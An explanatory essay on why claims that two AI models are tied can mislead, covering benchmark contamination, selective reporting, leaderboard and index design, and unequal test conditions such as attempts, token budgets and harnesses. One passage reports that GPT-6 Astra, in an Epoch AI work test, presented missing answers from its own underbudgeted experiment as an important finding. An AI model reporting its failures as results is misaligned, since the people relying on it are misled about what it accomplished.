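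OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is that many of the automatic checks were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Most often, the checks required a detail that the problem description never mentioned. In one case, they required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working repair that used another name would fail. Other checks tested for features that the description had left out.

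That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. Progress had slowed near that level, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Yet by September 2026 the top entry on one public leaderboard had reached 97%, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). If that leaderboard used the same 500 problems and the same checks, the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82. OpenAI's engineers may have been too strict in judging problems faulty. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates that only 5–10% of the problems have errors. The model may also have been good at guessing what the checks required, but an obvious possible explanation is that it had memorized the answers.

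OpenAI's other reason was that models had memorized some of the problems. It tested this by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three reproduced some of the original repairs or problem descriptions. Google's model reproduced details of the task and the exact repair when given only a problem's ID. This can happen without cheating, because the problems come from public software projects that many developers use as training data. Developers can also get much of the benefit without training on the problems themselves. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a suspicion that some choose training examples that closely resemble SWE-bench tasks.

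OpenAI competes with the other companies and could gain from discrediting a benchmark they do well on. But it was criticizing its own benchmark and found contamination in its own model, which makes the criticism more credible.

Contamination does not necessarily favor the company that claims parity, since its rivals' models may have seen the same problems. But memorized answers and faulty checks both push strong models toward similar scores. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro was 0.40 in log-odds on SWE-bench Verified but 1.51 on PortBench, which also tests software engineering. If neither model could pass any of the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score on SWE-bench Verified would be 83.6%, and the seven-point gap there would be about 1.4 in log-odds, close to the PortBench figure. That assumption is too strong, because OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that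 OpenAI considered almost impossible. Still, the calculation shows that a few dozen bad problems can make a large difference in ability look small.

A tie at 80% on SWE-bench Verified therefore shows very little beyond the fact that both models can program competently. A large gap is still informative, because a model that scored 50% would almost certainly be behind one that scored 80%.

Readers can judge the risk of contamination from the release material by comparing the date when the tasks became public with the model's release date. The HMMT problems in DeepSeek's table were about two months old when V4 Pro came out, so they were much less likely to be in its training data than problems from a 2024 benchmark. Readers can also look for a newer benchmark that tests the same skill. OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. V4 Pro scored 55.4%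 on it, against 57.3% for Opus 4.6 and 57.7% for GPT-5.4. These scores are better evidence of near-parity in coding than the tie on SWE-bench Verified. They also suggest that contamination alone probably doesn't explain V4 Pro's poor result on PortBench, since rewriting a whole program may require skills that repairing a bug does not.

Newer benchmarks also saturate quickly. *Beyond Passing Tests* lists Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores for models from DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot and Z.ai, and all five fall between 88.2% and 90.6%. DeepSeek's small model, V4.1-Flash, scored highest, ahead of Claude Opus 5. When scores are this close, their order is weak evidence of which company has the better model.

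### Comparisons with older models

A parity claim is also less useful if a stronger model has already surpassed the rival. The rivals in DeepSeek's main table were recent, but a stronger one was available almost immediately. CAISI's evaluation, published on May 1, included GPT-5.5, which beat Opus 4.6 on all nine benchmarks. Even if V4 Pro had matched Opus 4.6 on all of them, it would not have matched the best American model that month.

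DeepSeek compared V4 Pro with older rivals in some of its own tests. It collected about 200 coding tasks from its engineers' work and kept 30 of them for evaluation. V4 Pro passed 67%, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 70%, and the best model in the comparison passed 80%. DeepSeek writes that V4 Pro "approaches the level of Claude Opus 4.5". That is accurate, but Opus 4.5 was about half a year old, and the text doesn't mention that V4 Pro trailed the best model by 13 points. When the text of a release names a weaker rival than the table does, readers can judge claims of parity better from the table.

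A developer can also compare its model with different rivals on different tests. DeepSeek compared V4 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro on everyday Chinese writing, with Opus 4.5 on the hardest writing prompts and with Opus 4.6 on office work. It gave a sensible reason for using Gemini, which it had found to be the best outside model for Chinese writing. When a developer gives no such reason, it may have tried several rivals and reported only the most flattering comparison.

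### When the developer's choice is reasonable

Developers can reply that no company can run every benchmark, and that they report the tests their customers care about. Someone who wants a model to write Chinese, for example, has little reason to care how well it hacks into computers. *DeepSeek-V4* argues that standard benchmarks often fail to capture what people do with a model, so DeepSeek built tests around its users' main tasks. One of those tasks is Chinese writing, and graders preferred V4 Pro's everyday writing to Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 62.7% to 34.1%.

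This defense works if the developer claims parity only in the domain it tested, against a current rival, on tasks where good models still score differently. It is stronger if outsiders get the same result on other tests. V4 Pro meets most of these conditions in mathematics and science. In CAISI's tests it beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics competitions, though by only one to five points and on benchmarks that were nearly saturated. It also scored 74% to Opus 4.6's 72% on FrontierScience, a set of difficult science problems on which even GPT-5.5 reached only 79%. That two-point lead is too small to show that V4 Pro was better, but tests that DeepSeek didn't pick would have supported a claim that it equaled Opus 4.6 on this kind of question.

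DeepSeek could also have defended a claim about price. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar overall ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

The defense fails if the developer or a journalist then uses the selected tests to support a claim about overall ability, or if the tests are too weak to support even the narrow claim. DeepSeek's office-work test had 30 Chinese tasks, which human graders judged without knowing which model had produced which answer. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro had a "non-loss rate" (wins plus ties) of 63% against Opus 4.6. With so few tasks, two or three different verdicts would have moved the result by up to ten points. DeepSeek also surveyed 85 of its own developers and researchers, and 91% said, or leaned toward saying, that V4 Pro was ready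 to be their main coding model. Their opinion has some value because they had used it in their daily work, but they were rating their employer's product.

CAISI's suite doesn't represent every customer either. Few people need a model to translate command-line programs between programming languages, which is what PortBench tests, and outsiders cannot inspect the benchmark to see how well it reflects other work. A company choosing a model for a specific job would learn more by trying both models on that job.

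### How common selective reporting is

The broadest evidence comes from *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), which recorded all 231 benchmarks that 11 developers mentioned when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. A reader comparing two new models from their announcements would often have found few benchmarks in common.

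Developers also promoted benchmarks that they had written themselves, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic more recently used its own BioMysteryBench in the release of Claude Fable 5. Developers also kept citing Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test of expert knowledge, after errors in it were reported. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the test came afterward.

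The study found that developers report different benchmarks, which doesn't show that anyone hid a bad result. It covered text, image, audio and video models, and these need different tests. It also left out technical reports and model cards, where developers often publish more scores than in an announcement. To measure concealment directly, researchers would need the results that companies chose not to publish.

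Ho and colleagues came closer with an indirect test. If developers report only flattering benchmarks, or train their models to do well on the ones they report, models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. The researchers estimated models' abilities separately from nine benchmarks that at least one major lab had reported and ten that none had, all from 2024 or later. Models looked better on the reported benchmarks, but only by 0.12 units on a scale where the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year. That is roughly two and a half months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant.

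This is the best evidence that developers' tables are generally not badly skewed. Google DeepMind, which has a stake in the answer, paid for the work and two of its researchers took part, but the code is public. A more important limitation is that the test counts a benchmark as reported if any of eight labs ever reported it, so it cannot detect a lab that leaves out a popular benchmark on which its new model did badly. The result is also an average over many models, and one developer's table could be much more flattering than the average.

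Even an average bias of two and a half months would matter for parity claims, because the disputed leads are often only a few months long. And none of the checks described here would catch some practices, such as using different models for different benchmarks. Branford and Kraft cite an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 team had done this to get better results.

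## Checking what a tie on a leaderboard or index means

When an outside company runs the ranking, the developer doesn't choose the tests, but someone still has to decide what counts as a good answer and how to combine thousands of results into one number. Those decisions affect which models look equal. Arena's users judge the answers, while Artificial Analysis runs a set of benchmarks and decides how much each one counts, so a tie on one ranking means something different from a tie on the other.

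### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena's users can declare a tie between the two anonymous answers instead of picking one, and they learn the models' names only after voting. From all the votes, Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model a rating so that the differences between ratings match the votes as closely as possible. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that A wins a vote is:

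P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

For a 10-point difference, the higher-rated model's expected win rate is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.025)), or 0.514. It should win about 514 of every 1,000 votes that have a winner, an edge that hardly any user would notice. A 100-point difference gives 64%. Kimi K3's 48-point lead over Fable 5 in front-end coding in July gives 57%.

The same formula lets Arena compare models that have rarely been paired. If A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% against C, the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), so A should win 69% against C. This assumes voters' preferences are consistent, which may be wrong if A is better at poems and C at code.

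Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval with each rating. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese news site IT之家, lists two new entries in the general text ranking for November 16–22, 2026: Google's Gemini 4 Neon in third place at 1,513 ±9, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in seventh at 1,503 ±9. If the two errors are independent, the 10-point difference is uncertain by √(9² + 9²), or about 13 points either way. The votes are therefore compatible with anything from a lead of about 3 points for Fable to one of about 23 points for Neon, so the four-place gap between them means very little.

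A tie in launch week may only mean that too few people have voted, because the intervals shrink slowly as votes come in. Fable 5.2 had 5,216 votes, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 84,188 and an interval of ±3. Two models would need about 4,600 direct votes against each other for a 51.4% share to be clearly different from an even split.

### What voters reward

Fable 5.2 had the same Arena rating as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. By May, CAISI had found Opus 4.6 behind GPT-5.5 on all nine of its benchmarks, so Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have been as capable as Anthropic's newest model in November. The two models probably tied because most requests on Arena are easy enough for both to answer well, which leaves voters to choose on tone or presentation.

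Votes are still useful evidence. The requests are new and come from people using the models, so contamination is less of a problem. Votes suit work that users can judge by looking at it, such as a web page, but are much weaker evidence about a legal analysis or a proof, where a confident answer with a hidden mistake can easily win. Length and formatting also influence voters, and since 2024 Arena has offered a statistical adjustment for both. Votes on finished answers don't take the cost of those answers into account.

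The result also depends on which Arena ranking a headline refers to. Fable 5.2 was seventh for text but first for front-end coding and first in the agent ranking, which uses a percentage score instead of a rating. IT之家 warns readers not to compare scores across the rankings. A claim that two models are "tied on Arena" is incomplete without the name of the ranking and the interval.

### Llama 4 Maverick and private testing

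A developer can also tune a model to please Arena's voters. Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised an Arena rating of 1,417, second only to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's notes disclosed that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" optimized for conversation. Nobody could download that version, and its answers tended to be long, chatty and full of emojis. When Arena added the version Meta had released, it ranked 32nd, behind models that were many months old.

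Meta replied that the chat version was one of many custom variants it had experimented with. It also denied a separate accusation, circulating at the time, that it had trained its models on test sets. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized for human preference, and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could see what voters had liked.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond Meta. They found that Arena let some developers test many private variants and publish only the scores they wanted, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. In one experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training more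 than doubled its win rate on a related benchmark. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies, but Arena did not deny that private testing took place.

Arena replied that it had announced its policy on private testing a year earlier, that any developer could submit models, and that testing variants helped developers learn what people prefer. It disputed some of the paper's figures and argued that a lucky score would not last, because a released model keeps receiving new votes.

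That last argument holds for gains that come from luck. Suppose a developer tests 27 identical models, each with an interval of ±10 points, or a standard error of about five. The top scorer's result will on average be about 10 points (two standard errors) too high, and new votes will remove that advantage. But the variants usually differ, and a developer that picks the one voters like best keeps the benefit after release, even if the model is no better at anything else.

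After the Maverick case, Arena said it was updating its policies to prevent similar confusion. It did not accept the paper's proposal to publish the scores of every private variant, saying the public could not use those models. Arena's current rankings list the reasoning effort of most entries. For example, Fable 5.2 appears at "Max" in the text ranking and "xHigh" in the front-end ranking. A reader should therefore check that the name and setting on the leaderboard match the product on sale.

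### How Artificial Analysis builds its index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is an average of a model's benchmark scores, with a fixed weight for each benchmark. Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on October 27, gives a quarter of the weight to each of four subjects. The table compares it with version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in June, and sorts the older benchmarks roughly into the same subjects.

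| Subject | Version 4.1 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Office and business work | GDPval-AA v2 (20%), τ³-Bench Banking (14%) | AA-Briefcase (15%), AutomationBench-AA (5%), GDP.pdf (5%) |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (16%), SciCode (8%) | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%) |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond (6%), CritPt (6%) | Terminal-Bench-Science (15%), CritPt v2 hard subset (10%) |
| Knowledge and general reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam (12%), AA-Omniscience (12%), AA-LCR (6%) | AA-Omniscience v1.1 (15%), HLE-Diamond (10%) |

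In four months, Artificial Analysis replaced or revised every benchmark in the index. Benchmarks with no predecessor in version 4.1 make up 55% of version 5, and science's weight has roughly doubled. The share of the index that uses private tasks or answers also rose from 20% to 60%.

The choice of weights can decide a close contest. On version 5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57. Opus was four points ahead on FrontierCode 2.0, which grades software changes by whether a project's maintainer would accept them. It was four points behind on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research tasks at the command line. The two benchmarks have equal weight, so these differences cancel out. If Artificial Analysis had moved 10 percentage points of weight from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science, the gap would have changed by 0.10 × (4 + 4), or 0.8 points, in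 Astra's favor, removing most of Opus's lead. Coding matters more to some users and science to others, so there is no correct set of weights to settle who is ahead.

Chance matters at this scale too. For version 4.2, the company estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than one point either way, based on repeated runs of certain models. Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary, but not how much its score would change with different tasks. Terminal-Bench-Science has only 70 tasks, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about six points from the choice of tasks alone. At a weight of 15%, that adds almost a point of uncertainty to the index.

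Some scores also depend on other AI models' judgments. On AA-Briefcase, the private test of office projects, Artificial Analysis has panels of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade the work, though it also ranks those companies' products. Using all three should limit any bias toward one company's style, but the models could still all favor qualities that human clients don't. Artificial Analysis converts the ratings into index points with its own formula, which turns a 100-point difference in rating into 0.75 index points.

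Two models can also reach the same total by doing well on different benchmarks. Opus 5.5 led on three of version 5's nine benchmarks, and five other models led on the remaining six. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 12 points behind Opus overall, had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Models with similar scores can also differ in cost. Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task and GPT-6 Astra $6.24, while the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27.

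### How a new version of the index changes the gaps

A revision to an index can reorder models that have not changed. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the ranking from June 7, lists three Chinese models: MiniMax M3 at 54.7, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 53.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 51.5. Nine days later, on version 4.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro had moved from third of the three to joint first with MiniMax M3 at 44, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro had 42.

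Kimi K3 moved the other way. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that in July, on version 4.1, K3 was within three points of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol was within one. In September, on version 4.3, it put K3 six points behind Fable 5 and Sol three behind. The switch to version 5 made an even larger difference for K3's successor, K3.1 Pro. The best open-weight model had been three points behind the leader on version 4.3, while K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had yet to release, was 12 behind on version 5. A journalist could have accurately reported either gap on almost the same day.

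The larger gap is probably more informative about hard tasks. K3.1 Pro did worst relative to the leaders on Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 expert questions. Those two benchmarks account for about seven of the 12 points separating it from Opus 5.5. Older, easier tests may have hidden that weakness. But the gap also grew because of a decision to give science more weight, so it does not mean that Chinese models fell four times as far behind.

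The timing of an index's revisions can also affect whether two models tie. The changelog in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* shows that the company published its evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, version 4.2 of its index on September 4 and version 4.3 on September 7. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was first and Astra second on version 4.2, but they tied at 53 on version 4.3. Anyone who wrote that week that OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic was relying partly on a change to the index.

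Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had planned the changes for months and had held some back to keep the index stable during major launches. It had good reason to revise the index, because GPQA-Diamond, which it removed in version 4.2, no longer separated the best models. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, so an index that never changed would soon be useless. Still, a company that revises its index the day after a major evaluation cannot rule out that results it had already seen influenced the revision. Revising the index on a fixed schedule would help reduce that concern.

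Readers can avoid most of these problems by comparing scores only within the same version of an index and checking whether a tie existed before the latest revision. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track models over time on one scale.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026

Even a tie on a carefully built index may not carry over to a particular kind of work. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite index from Epoch AI, places models and benchmarks on a single scale. In November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top. But when Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

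*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the test worked in its October round. Epoch AI chose tasks its employees do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. Each model had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Staff graded the output against criteria they would apply to a colleague's work. The score is the percentage of criteria met, and only a score of 100% means Epoch AI would hand the task to the model.

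A score of 65% is therefore a failure, and some of the failures were serious. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where an Epoch AI designer had made a clean one. In November, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center.

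The October results make November's 17-point gap more surprising. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had tied at 65% on real work, and their ECI scores were close, at 164 and 166 according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The November pair was also close on the index. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model improved greatly at these tasks and OpenAI's did not improve.

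There are reasons to be careful with the 17-point gap. The October averages covered only five categories of work. If the November average did too, the gap would be statistically significant only if it was fairly consistent across categories, with a standard deviation below about 14 points. Very low scores for Astra in one or two categories could account for most of the gap. The criteria also vary in difficulty, so a model can gain points by meeting many easy ones. A single organization chose the tasks, wrote the criteria and graded the work. Before the October round, Epoch AI removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, which lowers the scores of models that are good at that task.

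Another large test that month had a different winner. SemiAnalysis built GDPx with 14 specialist data companies. Its 206 tasks cover 11 domains, including chip design, law, finance and biology. SemiAnalysis chose domains where it expects the most capable models to earn the most money, and deliberately left out others, such as government and insurance (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). The tasks are extremely hard, and the best model at launch scored 12%. By November 26, Astra was first with 19.3% and Fable was second with 16.4% (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

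That lead is about six tasks out of 206. If each task is pass or fail and the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 points, which is more than the 2.9-point lead. Both models attempted the same tasks, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller. But even if it were a third smaller, the lead would be only slightly more than one standard error. On this evidence, the two models are about level on GDPx, and the headline "OpenAI leads" is much too strong.

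Both companies' safety filters also complicate the result, because they block some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. SemiAnalysis recalculated the ranking without those domains and with partial credit for incomplete work, and an OpenAI model still came first. The original ranking is the better guide for customers, who will face the same filters.

| Measure | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
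|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's work tasks | 82% | 65% |
| GDPx | 16.4% | 19.3% |
| Arena, front-end coding | 1,824 ±16 | 1,766 ±15 |
| Arena, agent ranking | 27.4% | 13.9% |

The Epoch AI and GDPx results can both be right. Epoch AI tests the everyday work of a research group and gives credit for each criterion a model meets. GDPx mostly measures whether a model can finish very difficult specialist tasks, and a model may be better at one than the other. The evidence on software more consistently favors Fable. Fable is expected to win about 58% of Arena's front-end votes, and Kan and colleagues describe Astra as bad at software engineering despite its first place overall. Lee found a similar pattern in an earlier pair of models, with GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 on the mathematics part of the ECI but behind it on software engineering, 164 to 167.

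It is therefore reasonable to claim that Fable 5.2 and Astra are about equally capable overall, but that doesn't make them interchangeable for a customer. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, yet SemiAnalysis found that OpenAI's models gave much better value on GDPx and called Fable expensive. Fable scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, but took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*).

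## Checking whether the models were tested under the same conditions

A developer can report true scores on well-chosen benchmarks and still produce a false tie by giving one model better conditions than another. Developers usually disclose the difference, but in footnotes and small labels that most news stories leave out. The details worth checking there are the number of attempts, the reasoning effort, the token budget, the harness and the prompt, along with what happened when a model refused a task and who ran any open-weight model.

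### Number of attempts

Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 as the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Pichai and Hassabis (2023) reported a score of 90.0% in *Introducing Gemini*. Google's launch chart, whose figures DailyAI reprinted, listed GPT-4 at 86.4%. But Gemini Ultra had worked through each question 32 times, while GPT-4 was tested with the older "5-shot" method, in which the model sees five solved examples and then answers once.

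Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives scores for both models under both methods, and an appendix adds two more.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 samples, Google's method | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| 32 samples, most common answer | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| One answer, no written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% |

Gemini Ultra leads GPT-4 by 2.7 points under Google's method but trails it by 2.7 under 5-shot prompting. It also trails under the other two methods, though by only 0.2 points in one of them. In Google's method, the model writes out its reasoning 32 times, and the most common answer counts if enough of the answers agree. Otherwise, the model gives its most probable answer without written reasoning. This fallback raised Gemini Ultra's score by five points but didn't change GPT-4's.

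Google's chart did label both methods, and Gemini Ultra won when both models used the new one. But ordinary users couldn't get 32 samples per question. In *Gemini 1.0* (December 2023), thezvi pointed out that Gemini Ultra was weaker at 5-shot and wondered when Google would build the 32-sample method into its products. DailyAI misread the label, describing the 32 samples as "32 examples", which would be a different method.

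OpenAI made a similar comparison when it launched GPT-4o. According to Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, OpenAI reported 88.7% on MMLU for GPT-4o with written reasoning, next to rivals' scores without it. Under the same conditions as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI disclosed the difference in a caption.

xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (February 2025) reported that Grok 3 scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with its "highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". In cons@64, the model attempts each problem 64 times and submits its most common answer, which can raise its score a great deal. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. It would average 40% on that problem with one attempt, but with 64 attempts the right answer would almost always be the most common.

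| Model | One attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| OpenAI o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | not in the chart |

Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* reports that xAI's chart made both Grok models look better than o3-mini (high) by comparing their 64-attempt scores with its one-attempt score. The competition has only 30 problems, so with one attempt each, Grok 3 trailed by about three problems and Grok 3 mini by between one and two.

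Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company was following OpenAI's own practice. Data Phoenix found this unconvincing because OpenAI had given 64 attempts to the model it wanted to beat, showing that o3-mini with one attempt outscored the older o1 with 64, whereas xAI gave the extra attempts to its own model. Others in the dispute argued that even equal attempts would be unfair unless the models also used similar amounts of computing power. This objection is reasonable, since one long attempt can use more computing power than many short ones, but it doesn't justify xAI's chart, which equalized neither attempts nor computing power.

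The number of attempts appears in labels such as "pass@1" (one attempt, often averaged over several runs), "maj@32" or "cons@64" (the most common answer from 32 or 64 attempts), and "pass@5" (success if any of five attempts is right). If the labels differ within a row, the scores in that row cannot establish that the models are tied.

### Reasoning effort and token budget

A model can also do better on a single attempt if it spends longer computing before it answers. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath problems, while most rivals scored around 2%. On April 18, 2025, Epoch AI published a score of about 10% for the released version of o3. A rival that scored 10% that spring would have seemed far behind o3 if compared with the December score, but would have matched the released version.

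Several differences could explain why OpenAI's score for o3 was higher than Epoch AI's. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, notes that OpenAI's figure came from a prerelease version and that the set of problems had changed. OpenAI described the released model as "tuned for speed", according to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more computing power per problem. It also reports that OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290.

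The change in problems probably cannot explain the whole drop. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger set included all 180, a model that solved the same 45 and none of the new problems would still score 45/290, or 15.5%. So the model, the harness or the amount of thinking must have made a difference too.

OpenAI's smaller o3-mini (high) had a similar gap. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that OpenAI got over 32% by prompting the model to use a Python tool, while Epoch AI got 11% with its own harness. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 20% on the larger set, so the new problems probably don't explain this gap either. Both cases show that a launch score may describe a version or a setting that customers cannot buy, but neither shows that OpenAI invented a score.

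A footnote to the results table should give the reasoning effort used for every model, and readers should check whether customers get that setting by default. Kimi K3 passes this check because the maximum effort in Moonshot AI's table is also the model's default. Matching effort labels are only a rough guide. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) requested "high" effort throughout their tests in *Finding the Right Fit*, but warned that the same label may not mean the same amount of thinking in different harnesses.

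Token budgets can create a gap by cutting off a model that writes a lot. CAISI counts every output token in full, each new input token at 23% and all input, including text the model rereads, at another 2%. Suppose a model writes 200,000 tokens while repairing a program, reads 400,000 new ones and processes five million in total. Its weighted use is:

200,000 + 0.23 × 400,000 + 0.02 × 5,000,000 = 392,000

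That is within CAISI's limit of 500,000 tokens for SWE-bench Verified. A model that read the same material but wrote 350,000 would reach 542,000 and fail, even if it was one step from a correct repair. This may be a fair result for a customer who cares about speed, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't do the work.

The same number of tokens can also cost much more with one model than with another. In the UK institute's simulated network attack, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. AISI estimates that such an attempt costs about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Someone could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus.

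Evaluators can test whether their token limit affects the result by raising it. On its shorter cybersecurity tasks, UK AISI allowed five attempts of 2.5 million tokens each. It then repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens per task and a larger set of tasks, and again matched each open model to the same closed models. This makes it less likely that the original limit caused the gap on those tasks.

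### Harness

Li and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks. They also tested Claude and GPT in their developers' own harnesses. The table shows the scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 |
| Developer's own (Claude Code, Codex) | 49.2% | 55.6% | −6.3 |
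| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 |

An evaluator using only OpenHands could report that Claude was ahead, while one using only PI could report that it was far behind. With each model in its best harness, GPT solved 38 tasks and Claude 36, which is effectively a tie. Chance could explain Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands, but the gap between the models shifts by 38 points between OpenHands and PI. That is about three standard errors if the results are independent, so the harness almost certainly affected the comparison.

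The researchers read the run records to find out why. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, and on two of the benchmarks, 34 runs got stuck waiting for a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra sets its own limits on most commands, so it relies less on the harness to stop them. OpenHands ends a run when a model repeats the same failing action, and it ended 48 runs in which Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. K3 scored 11% on Terminal-Bench 4 in OpenHands and 29% in openJiuwen, so the 13% that Artificial Analysis measured for K3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 may depend as much on the harness as on the model.

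*PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks that involve several languages, reports that the ranking of an American and a Chinese model reversed when the harness changed. In Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 78.5%. In Codex, OpenAI's harness, Opus scored 69.8% and GLM-5.1 scored 78.1%. An evaluator who ran both models in Codex would have tested them under the same conditions and concluded that the Chinese model was better.

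Other studies find smaller effects. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three harnesses and found that none was consistently best. Their average scores across models differed by at most about two points, and in eight of the 12 single-model comparisons the scores were within five points. These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because a harness can help one model and hurt another without changing the average. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that the size of the effect depends on the benchmark.

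But even five points can matter when the best models are close. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a SWE-bench Pro leaderboard on which six leading models using the same harness scored within 4.9 points of each other. Changing the harness changed Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found a similar pattern in public SWE-bench results, where scores typically varied by 15.6 points for one model in different harnesses and by 12.0 points for different models in one harness. Some of that spread is noise, because repeated entries with the same model and harness typically differed by 5.4 points.

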